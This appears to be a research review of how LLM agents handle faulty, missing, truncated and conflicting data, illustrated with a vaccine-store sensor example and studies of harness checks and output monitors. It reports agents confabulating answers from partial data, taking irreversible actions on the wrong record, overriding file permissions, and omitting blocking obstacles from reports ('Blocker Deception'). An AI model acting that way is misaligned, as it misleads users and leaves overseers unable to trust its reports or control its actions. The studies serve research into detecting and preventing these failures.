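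For other cases, the harness can use two simpler checks. It can change a filter's value and see whether the count changes, or reject any parameter that the API's documentation doesn't list. Of 15 public research APIs, 10 ignored at least one filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. For example, ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

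Evidence of a fault turned out to be necessary but not nearly sufficient:

| Protection | Wrong answers when the API was faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Judge sees the extra queries and advises the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge sees the extra queries and the harness blocks what it rejects | 6.1% |
| Harness warns the agent that a check failed | 70.1% |
| Same warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
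| SilentGuard: harness withholds the value | 1.7% |

When the judge could only advise, it flagged most of the faulty results, but the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of those runs. Part of the reason was that nobody had told the agents they could decline to answer. Allowing them to say "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Similar caution had almost no effect when the agents had no failed check to act on.

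Newer models had the same problem. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than the average open-weight model. SilentGuard reduced that to zero. When three GPT-5.6 models were told to run the consistency check themselves, their wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but they answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, down from 92.1%.

### The price of withholding

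When the API was faulty, SilentGuard rarely found the right answer. It ended 95.8% of runs with "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% without it to 2.4% with it. On fault-free tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with or without it. The number of correct answers lost therefore depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of runs met a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. SilentGuard is clearly the better choice for a vaccine store, because an unanswered question just means that somebody has to check the refrigerator.

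Sometimes the agent can recover. In a test on nine real APIs, agents received documentation with one misnamed filter. Rejecting undocumented parameters raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, without a consistency check on the counts. The error message usually listed the valid parameters, so the agent could try again.

An API that is consistently wrong still passes the check. For example, if it treats "batch_1" as also matching "batch_10", the counts may still add up. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finalizing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. They also tried having the harness repair the count by another route, but on the same six kinds of fault this released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which is arguably worse than having no check.

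### Few tests use physical sensors

All of these experiments concern software. Few tests of language-model agents involve faulty physical sensors, and the closest ones don't cover the situation in the vaccine store, where an agent has to notice a bad reading among good ones.

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) gave a simulated robot arm an outdated view of the block it had to pick up. The delay never exceeded half a second, and the error was 2.5 cm, which the gripper could tolerate. The language model planned from a single snapshot, so it had no second reading to compare it with. It did exactly as well as a scripted planner under the physical faults, but the test used one small model and five runs per setting, so the result provides little evidence about detection.

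Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, had agents manage a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. They mention sensor degradation as a reason real environments change, but their experiment changed the weather, location and soil, not the sensors.

In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), an agent reviewed the analysis of 203 real optical spectra. The standard procedure had visibly failed on 20 of them. The agent recovered a value for 16 of these and returned none for the other four rather than forcing one. It kept all 183 values that the standard procedure had returned, so the experiment can't show whether it would have caught a plausible but wrong value.

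Other tests tell the agent what to look for. In *Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy* (2025), an agent assigned to find broken thrusters identified them correctly in every trial, but an agent with a different job might not have checked the thrusters.

An agent may also make little use of its readings. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) reports tests in which numerical readings had almost no influence on the models' decisions, even though the sensor data were always correct. The researchers used only correct data so that they could distinguish an inability to use sensors from reasonable distrust of them. An agent like that could miss a stuck probe because it hardly used the probe's numbers.

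Research on robots without language models has gone further. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) injected stuck readings, drift and other faults into simulated walking robots. Its method identified the faulty sensor for 6 of 13 faults on one robot and 8 of 13 on another. Sensor diagnosis is evidently hard even for a program built only for that purpose.

### Catching probe A

The reading from probe A in the vaccine store got stuck at 4.1 °C at 14:00 on day 10. Checking any single record can't reveal the fault, because 4.1 °C is a safe temperature for storing vaccines.

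If a probe's last 24 records all have the same raw value, the probe may be stuck. This check needs only three fields: time, source and raw value. Ocean scientists have long used a similar rule. IOOS, the US ocean-observing programme, strongly recommends a "flat line test" for temperature data, along with tests for spikes and sudden changes (IOOS, 2020).

Choosing how long a flat stretch to allow is the difficult part. Suppose a healthy probe repeats its previous reading half the time, independently of what came before. A new run of readings then starts in half of the 8,760 hours in a year, and we would expect 8,760 × 0.5 × 0.5^23 runs a year to reach at least 24 identical readings, or about one every 1,900 years. A 24-hour rule would almost never raise a false alarm, and it would catch probe A at 13:00 on day 11, a day before probe B returned 9.3.

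But vaccine probes are often much steadier than that. Iowa HHS, the state's health department, recommends buffered probes, which sit in a material that warms and cools slowly, as the vaccines do. If such a probe repeats its previous reading nine times out of ten, the same rule raises about 78 false alarms a year. Other real equipment can also give flat readings when nothing is wrong. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark based on building data, attributes the flat stretches in its sensor records mainly to machines that run intermittently or seasonally. The threshold should therefore be based on each probe's readings from when it was working properly. The log should also keep the raw value, since rounding to whole degrees would make almost any refrigerator's readings look stuck.

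Ordinary code should do this calculation. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne et al., 2025) found that language models diagnosed faults best when given summary statistics instead of raw sensor data. A line such as "probe A: 24 readings, variance 0" is much easier to act on than 24 numbers scattered through a long context.

Comparing the two probes is another option. On day 12 they differ by 5.2 °C, which shows that something is wrong but not which probe to trust. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that correlated sensors can also agree and still be wrong. For example, if the gateway froze and kept sending old readings, probes A and B would both look steady. Recording when the probe took each measurement, as well as when the reading arrived, would expose that fault in a single row.

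A known test value can show which probe is wrong. In a mixture of ice and water, a working probe's reading falls to about 0 °C, while probe A's stays at 4.1 °C. The test also catches drift, which the variance check misses. Somebody has to do the test by hand, so running it every hour is impractical, but less frequent tests are probably enough for drift. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, examined 40 commercial temperature loggers and found that typical use at vaccine providers had hardly affected their calibration.

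Drift is more dangerous if the refrigerator's thermostat uses the same probe. As the probe's readings drift too low, the thermostat lets the refrigerator warm up until the readings look normal again. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) notes that control loops can hide faults in this way. The log would show a steady 4 °C while the vaccines got warmer, and only a separate probe or a test value would reveal the error.

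When a check fails, the harness must either warn the agent or withhold the reading. SilentGuard withholds a value if the estimated chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. For a check learned from n clean examples, it estimates that chance as 1/(n + 2). If each full day of normal readings counts as one example, probe A has nine examples by the time it gets stuck. The estimate is then 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent would get only a warning. Most of the agents in SilentGuard's tests carried on after a warning. The harness would need 98 clean days before it could withhold the value.

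A vaccine store has good reason to act sooner, because a false alarm only sends somebody to check the refrigerator, while a missed alarm can mean losing the vaccines. The harness could replace the 4.1 with "no verified reading from probe A since day 10" as soon as the check fails. It would also have to withhold C, which gives probe A half the weight. The agent would then have only probe B's 9.3 to report.

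## What do agents do when data are missing?

When the harness withholds probe A's reading, it marks the reading as missing, but most gaps in an agent's data are unmarked. Suppose the vaccine agent's notes contain no temperature for 03:00. The agent may never have asked for one, the gateway may have been down, or compaction may have removed a reading that did arrive. The notes look the same in every case, but the right next step differs.

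| Kind of absence | Example | What the agent sees | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never requested | The agent skipped the 03:00 check | Nothing | Request the reading |
| Truly empty | The agent asked for readings above 8 °C, and there were none | An empty list | Accept the answer |
| Refused | The gateway rejected the agent's password | An error | Use another source or report the gap |
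| Timed out | The gateway did not reply in time | An error | Try again |
| Truncated | The agent asked for the whole night, and the reply stopped at 02:00 | A shorter list | Request the rest |
| Lost from context | The reading arrived, but compaction removed it | Nothing | Fetch the stored record |

An empty result is useful when it means the store has no matching data, but it is easy to confuse with a failure because a service may also return an empty list when it misinterprets the query. Truncated results can also mislead an agent, because the rows it receives are genuine and nothing in them shows that others are missing.

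### Breaking real tools

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools and compared the agents' answers with the correct ones. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the obvious one fails.

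In each faulted run, the researchers inject one of nine faults into one tool call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, so each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults are permanent, and the agent has to find another way to answer or admit that it can't. Some of the faults are entirely real. In a permission denial, for example, the operating system refuses to open the file.

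Four models attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each final answer as correct, as an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result), or as confabulated (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value). Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 94% of these grades on a sample.

| Model | Confabulated | Honest failure | Correct |
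|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but confabulated more than three times as often. All four models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the two Llama models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to today's strongest agents. The differences between faults may apply to them better.

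| Fault | Confabulated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
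| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many confabulations as any other fault. Its 38.3% confabulation rate is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred it changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. If every confabulation came from a run with damaged data, the rate in those runs was about 56%. On web responses, the fault rescales numbers instead of removing rows, so a few of these runs tested wrong values rather than missing ones.

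Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects confabulation more than the model does. The fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance and the model for 3.8%, so they are right, but most of the variance comes from something else, perhaps the task.

Agents almost never got past a permission denial, partly because the testbed stopped them from changing the permissions themselves. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Outside a test, though, changing the permissions may be the wrong response, because somebody may have locked the file for a reason.

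### Half the data can be worse than none

In one run, an agent had to report total revenue, but a truncated read gave it only half of the rows. It answered that total revenue "across all rows" was $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The agent correctly added the rows it received but confabulated the claim that they were all the rows.

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts damaged data when it first sees them, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them. They contrast this with the more familiar explanation that an agent invents something under the pressure of repeated failures. As evidence against that explanation, they report that agents confabulated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, but in 7.0% when they retried it three times or more.

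That comparison is weaker than it looks. A truncated reply never visibly fails, so all the runs with truncated data count as having no retries, and they raise the first figure. For permission denials and login errors alone, the confabulation rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. A more informative result is that agents repeated the damaged call at most once in 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data. They repeated it in too few runs to show whether doing so helps.

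A second experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers took 27 tasks, broke the same call each time and changed only what came back.

| What the broken call returned | Confabulated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading part of the data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

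Replacing partial data with a clear refusal mostly turned confabulations into correct answers, while the share of honest failures barely changed. Presumably, the refusal made it clear that the agents had no data, so they looked for the other route. Every model confabulated less after a refusal, but the size of the drop varied. DeepSeek-V4 confabulated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

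The empty result did nearly as well as the refusal, but these tasks were about data that ought to exist, so agents had a reason to be suspicious of it. An agent checking whether any vaccine got too warm would have less reason to be suspicious, because an empty list is the desired answer.

### Checking the answer afterwards

Kaynar and colleagues also built a safeguard, the Monitor. Once an error has appeared, a second model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send it advice. When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor runs a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

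- **Source of the values.** The code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if it finds none of them.
- **Missing values.** If the answer contains nothing to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
- **Arithmetic.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection for an unfound value, because a correct total need not appear in any tool output.
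- **Relevance.** For the remaining answers, a language model checks whether the agent answered the question it was asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection does limited harm. Code does most of the checking because models did it badly. When an earlier version just asked a model whether an answer was fabricated, its 118 rejections affected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

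With the full Monitor, confabulations fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The advice probably accounts for some of the improvement, since the supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is stronger than any of the four agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent closest to Sonnet in ability, confabulated less, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

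On partial data, the Monitor reduced confabulations only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the relevance check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than without the Monitor. In the case of the $32,000 answer, no error appeared, so nothing triggered a review by the supervising model. The code would add up the rows the agent had received, also get $32,000, and pass the answer. The relevance check would not catch it either, because the answer is relevant to the question. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted.

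None of these checks determines how many rows there should have been. The agents' command line included a line-counting program, so a harness could have obtained that number independently of the truncated read.

### Asking for honesty, and room to think

A simpler safeguard is to instruct the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This reduced confabulations from 17.3% to 13.7% with almost no loss of correct answers. The rate fell from 15% to 6% after permission denials, but went from 38% to 40% on partial data. An agent that believes it has all the rows will not think the instruction applies. Similarly, permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped little until a check had failed.

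Letting agents reason in writing before they act made a bigger difference. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, confabulations rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% in runs with partial data. The share of correct answers did not change, so the extra confabulations replaced honest failures. Writing out their reasoning apparently let agents note that a result looked incomplete. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, which seems to conflict with this result, but that study compared different models rather than changing one setting in the same agents.

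### One record and a count of the rest

Reasoning works better when the agent has a sign that something is missing. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied that sign while keeping the request the same. In one of their 16 scenarios, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match and the user doesn't say which one to cancel, so the agent should ask before it cancels anything.

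The researchers tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models available in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). The table gives the share of runs in which an agent went ahead with the irreversible action.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
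| The same, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The same, with a note in the result that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the count showed a second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. The earlier agents often ignored it, although most of them could state the count correctly when asked. More reasoning also helped. One earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record less than 10% of the time at low reasoning effort and more than 90% of the time at high effort.

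Without any sign that data were missing, the newest models did no better than the old ones, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no future model can do better either. An agent's choice can depend only on its instructions and what it has read. If every lookup returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases. Telling the agent in the prompt to be careful can lower that probability, but it lowers it equally for the safe case, with one match, and the dangerous case, with two.

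The same thing happened in tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where one lookup finds customers by name and zip code but returns only the first match. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. The two newest models tested did so in about one in five. Agents look for missing data when something prompts them to, and otherwise continue without it. These results are probably the best available hint of how current agents would handle RetryRealistic's truncated files.

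Tools often return partial results without marking them as partial. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five gave no indication that more existed. Some tools dropped this information even though it was available. For example, the payment company Stripe returns a flag called "has_more", but one of the tools that pass its customer list to agents removes it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no field for marking a tool's result as partial.

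An agent may also fail to fetch the rest of a shortened response when it could. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that shortens long responses from services such as issue trackers before passing them to coding agents. No agent requested the second part of a shortened response. The logs come from a single product, and the researchers have not confirmed the result elsewhere. The agents were also doing ordinary coding work, where skipping a page seems less risky than cancelling the wrong flight.

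An item's rank in a list of results matters much less than whether the list includes it at all. Petrova and her co-authors gave five models a list of files that always contained the right one and asked them to pick it. Ranking the right file first in about 70% of tasks instead of 50% changed accuracy by less than three percentage points for every model, a smaller effect than the researchers had expected.

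A count is useful only if something compares it with an expected number. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, some user requests included an expected number. When users asked an agent to delete a record and said it was empty, but the search result showed one item in it, agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when users said nothing about the contents. But when users said there was only one matching reservation and the count showed two, agents went ahead in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without that statement. Agents seem to have checked the user's statement in the first case and trusted it in the second, so the harness should do the comparison.

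### When the input has left the context

In all of these experiments, the data never reached the agent. Compaction instead removes data the agent once had. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple task in which the agent alternately stores a four-digit number and recalls an earlier one. The harness kept only the last four results in the context, so some of the numbers were gone when the agent needed them, and it had no way to get them back.

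On those steps, four models gave the right number 11.3% of the time on average. Accuracy was 100% when the researchers put the missing number back, and 0% when they inserted an unrelated number of the same length instead, presumably because the models used that number. The errors were therefore caused by the missing information, not the length of the prompt.

The 11.3% more likely came from agents copying a number they could still see than from lucky guesses, which is the researchers' explanation. A blind guess at a four-digit number is right once in 10,000 tries. Copying would sometimes work because an earlier recall step may have written the missing number into the context again under a different label.

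The scoring gave credit for correct answers and didn't penalize wrong ones, so agents had no reason not to guess, and these rates can't show how often they would decline to answer if declining were a real option. The transcripts are more informative. In another task, each step adds a new number to two earlier answers. At step 7 of one example, the agent needed its answers from steps 1 and 5 but could see only the one from step 5. The correct result was 6392. GPT-5.6 answered 3090 without mentioning that anything was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it still had and then also gave 3090. The two models probably filled the gap in the same way, perhaps by treating the missing answer as zero. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the answer from step 1 was missing but continued anyway.

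Gaps like this cause errors in later answers. In one run of 64 steps, the agent made no arithmetic mistakes, but 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 were wrong because the agent added up numbers that were already wrong.

More memory doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In the adding task, a step can refer to any of the previous 16 answers. A harness that kept exactly those 16 scored 93%. Another harness also had room for 16, but discarded the answer the agent had used least recently, and it scored 41%. A vaccine agent could easily make the same mistake by discarding readings from day 3 that nobody looks at until someone asks on day 30 whether a vial is safe.

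Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for missing information in real work, using 67,074 runs of OpenHands, a coding agent. The harness had clipped at least one view of a file in 31% of the runs. They then picked out runs in which the clipped part contained a line that the known solution changes. Agents that later saw the line before they started editing the file solved 48.5% of their tasks, compared with 35.8% for agents that didn't. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for task difficulty, so it is still unproven that clipping makes agents less successful in everyday coding.

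### Obstacles that go unreported

Claude Opus 4.6 at least mentioned the missing answer in its reply, but an agent can also leave a gap out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI was already testing for similar behaviour in September, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a test with a broken search tool under the heading of deceptive interactions with users.

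GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, so better models alone don't eliminate this failure. It also needs a different remedy from silent ingestion, because an agent that doesn't report a missing file has presumably already seen the error, whereas an agent that adds up half the rows still needs to learn that the rest exist. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. The harness handles the requests itself, so it could also attach a list of every failed request to the agent's final report, regardless of what the agent writes.

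### Three hours without a gateway

Suppose the gateway in the vaccine store is down from 02:00 until just before 05:00. Probes A and B work that night, but their readings for 02:00, 03:00 and 04:00 never arrive. At 06:00 the agent requests the readings from those hours. The gateway is running again and returns an empty list with a success code.

An agent that takes the list at face value might write that there were no temperature problems overnight. How misleading the reply is depends on what the agent asked for:

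| Request at 06:00 | Reply | Reply with a count |
|---|---|---|
| All readings from 02:00 to 04:00 | Empty list | 0 of 6 expected readings |
| Readings above 8 °C from 02:00 to 04:00 | Empty list | 0 too warm, out of 0 readings checked |
| All readings from the past 24 hours | 42 readings, the highest 5.1 °C | 42 of 48 expected readings |

Only the request for all readings from the three hours gives an obviously strange reply. A search for readings above 8 °C would also return an empty list if the store were healthy, so the agent needs to know how many readings the search covered. An empty list is good news if the search covered six readings, but it gives no information about the temperature if there were no readings to search.

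The 24-hour request is the most dangerous because the reply looks like a normal day's readings. If the agent writes that the temperature never rose above 5.1 °C, it makes the same mistake as the agent with the $32,000. The Monitor would accept the claim because 5.1 is among the readings.

The expected count comes from the schedule. Two probes that each take one reading an hour should produce 6 readings in three hours and 48 in a day. For data without a schedule, such as sales records, the harness can get a total through a separate query. The expected count must not come from the reply it is meant to check, because a gateway that has lost six of the day's 48 readings will report a total of 42.

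The harness can then record the absence as an observation in its own right:

| Time | Source | Request | Status | Raw value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20, 06:00 | Gateway | Probes A and B, 02:00 to 04:00 | Incomplete: 0 of 6 | Empty list |

"Incomplete" is more accurate here than "timed out" or "refused", because at 06:00 nobody knows the cause. In the other records, both probes have a gap at the same hours and normal readings on either side, so the fault is probably in the gateway or the network rather than a probe. If the gateway also records when it last started, a start shortly before 05:00 would almost confirm that the gateway caused the gap.

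The cause of the gap matters because a power cut that stops the gateway may also stop the refrigerator. Filling the gap with the night's average would then hide the hours when the vaccines were most at risk.

The agent can still draw a conclusion about those hours if it labels the conclusion as an inference. Suppose probe B read 4.5 °C at 01:00 and 4.7 °C at 05:00, and an earlier test showed that the refrigerator warms by at most 0.8 °C an hour with the power off and the door shut. In four hours it could have reached at most 4.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 7.7 °C, which is within the limit. If it can warm by 1.5 °C an hour, it could have reached 10.5 °C, and the two normal readings are not enough to clear the vaccines. Both conclusions assume the door stayed shut, which somebody can check.

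The daily summary could then read "42 of 48 readings received, highest 5.1 °C, none from 02:00 to 04:00." The agent should request the missing readings again later, since many temperature loggers keep their own copy. If the readings arrive, the harness should add them as new records with their arrival times and keep the old record of the gap. Anyone who reads the log can see which readings the agent had at 06:00 and which it received later.

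## Where do conflicting observations get lost?

Counting readings exposes a gap, but it can't expose a conflict, because every expected reading may have arrived. Suppose somebody replaces the stuck probe A in the vaccine store. At 14:00 on day 25, the new probe A returns 4.0 °C and probe B returns 9.4 °C. The gateway publishes their mean, a safe-looking 6.7 °C. Even if the agent ignores the mean, the conflict can disappear at any of four points before it reaches the daily summary:

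| Point of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Never read | The agent requests only probe A's reading |
| Read but not passed on | A sub-agent reads 9.4 from probe B and reports only that the probe is online |
| Overwritten in memory | The memory has room for one temperature, and 4.0 replaces 9.4 |
| Seen and settled without comment | The agent decides that probe B is faulty and writes "4.0 °C, normal" |

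Each needs a different safeguard. Reading more sources, for example, doesn't help an agent that already has both readings and mentions only one.

### Planted conflicts in legal documents

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted conflicts in documents and traced where teams of agents lost them. They used 11 tasks from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, in which agents review a collection of business documents and write a report on any red flags. They changed a recurring number in some folders but not others, so two documents might give different revenue for the same year. They planted 73 of these conflicts, five to seven per task, and gave the agents no hint of them. They counted a conflict as detected only if the report flagged that specific discrepancy and described the numbers correctly.

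The agents worked under three policies:

- **None.** One agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- **Optional.** A lead agent can read documents itself, create workers to read them, or both.
- **Required.** Each worker reads an assigned part of the collection, and the lead writes the report without opening the documents.

Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) attempted every task twice under each policy, with roughly equal budgets. The models therefore had 438 chances to detect a conflict under each policy.

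To find the point of loss, the researchers used a measure called Pair Recall. For conflict i, let Gᵢ be the pair of contradictory claims, and let Eᵢ(t) be whichever of those claims are present at stage t of the work. Then:

Pair Recall(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Gᵢ ⊆ Eᵢ(t)]

N is the number of chances, and 1[…] equals 1 if both claims are present and 0 otherwise. Finding only one claim scores 0, because nobody can see a contradiction in a single number. At the reading stage, a claim is present if any agent on the team has read it, so a team can score well even if no single agent has read both.

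| Stage | None | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both claims | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The lead had both claims | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both claims | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Forcing agents to delegate increased the share of conflicts for which they read both claims, but reduced the share that they flagged. The workers read both claims in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 (35.2%). The lead could not open the documents, so it could not recover the rest.

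A lone agent lost most of its conflicts later. It had read both claims in half of the cases but usually left at least one out of its report, much as agents in failed runs overlooked evidence already in their input. The study can't show how often the agent noticed a conflict but didn't report it, and how often it never compared the two claims.

### One reader or two

When delegation was required, the final report flagged 34.2% of the conflicts if one worker had read both claims, but 10.0% if two workers had each read one.

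Difficulty explains little of the gap between those groups. Two claims in the same folder are probably easier to connect, but lone agents flagged 22.5% of the first group's conflicts and 18.9% of the second's. When the claims were divided, the workers did worse than lone agents, even though the comparison favours the workers. It includes only conflicts where they had found both claims, while a lone agent may have missed one.

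Workers left out at least one claim in 73.2% of the divided pairs, compared with 50.5% when one worker had read both, probably because a revenue figure looks ordinary until you see a different one. The 9.4 °C reading from probe B is a relatively easy case because it breaks a known limit, so a sub-agent has a reason to report it. If probe A returned 4.0 °C and probe B returned 7.4 °C, two sub-agents could each truthfully report a normal temperature, even though the 3.4 °C difference suggests that something is wrong.

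The lead sometimes failed to flag a conflict even when it received both claims. It flagged 52 of the 72 conflicts (72.2%) in which a single worker supplied both claims, but only 6 of the 35 (17.1%) in which the claims came from different workers. Some of that difference may arise because a worker that reports two figures for the same thing often points out the conflict itself.

### Why optional delegation did best

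Optional delegation had the highest detection rate for all three models. The obvious explanation is that the lead could use workers and still open the documents itself, which fits Claude Haiku 5.5 well. The share of conflicts for which it read both claims rose from 21.2% when it worked alone to 56.2% with optional workers, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% to 30.1%.

This explanation fits the two GPT models less well. They created workers in only 19 of 44 runs, and those workers reported both claims in one case per model. Their detection rates still rose, by 7.5 and 2.1 percentage points, but workers reported both claims too rarely to explain the increases. With only 11 tasks, some of the improvement may be chance.

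Requiring delegation also changed three things at once: the lead had to use workers, each worker had a separate part of the collection, and the lead lost access to the documents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these made the results worse. Their results are stronger evidence against strict separation than against delegation itself. None of the three models is its developer's strongest, and even the best combination missed about 70% of the conflicts.

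One possible improvement is for the lead to name the important quantities in advance and for every worker to return each value it found with the document it came from. Ordinary code could then group the values by quantity and flag any that differ. Workers would have to use the same names, because the code would miss a conflict if one worker wrote "revenue" and another wrote "turnover". Zhang and colleagues propose testing new reporting rules but haven't done so yet.

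### Summaries of summaries

The workers in that study usually had only one handoff where a conflict could get lost, but an agent that runs for months has many handoffs, because every compaction is a handoff to itself. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of handoffs with six models and found that most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. The vaccine agent should therefore write its monthly report from the readings rather than from thirty daily summaries.

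Handoffs can also keep a number and lose the words that qualify it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a privacy version of this problem, in which summaries keep the facts the next agent needs but tend to drop phrases restricting their use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, where the stored memory kept the claim but implied more authority than its source had. In the same way, "Probe A, which nobody has tested yet, returned 4.0" can become "the store is at 4.0", and a later agent then has no reason to take probe B seriously.

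A note can also make a disagreement look like a consensus. One of the handoffs in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) repeats agreement or low-risk language to test whether dissent gets lost. For example, a note might describe the store as normal three times and mention probe B once.

### Conflicts that nobody can settle yet

Conflicting observations can also get lost in memory systems, because many of them try to hold one current value for each fact. *LEDGER* (2026) points out that an update in Mem0, one such system, overwrites the stored text, so the earlier value is lost.

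*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often memory systems lose a conflict. Its benchmark, TANGLE, contains 541 conflicts in an assistant's memories of its user, none of which can be settled with the information available. Some involve a preference that depends on the situation, and others a habit that keeps changing. In the largest group, sources disagree. For example, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim, but someone has verbally granted an exception to the written policy, and it is unclear whether that person had the authority to grant it.

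Four memory systems extracted notes from long series of conversations. Letta preserved the conflict in full in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The incomplete notes often contained useful facts but lacked the date, situation or source needed to see why they conflicted.

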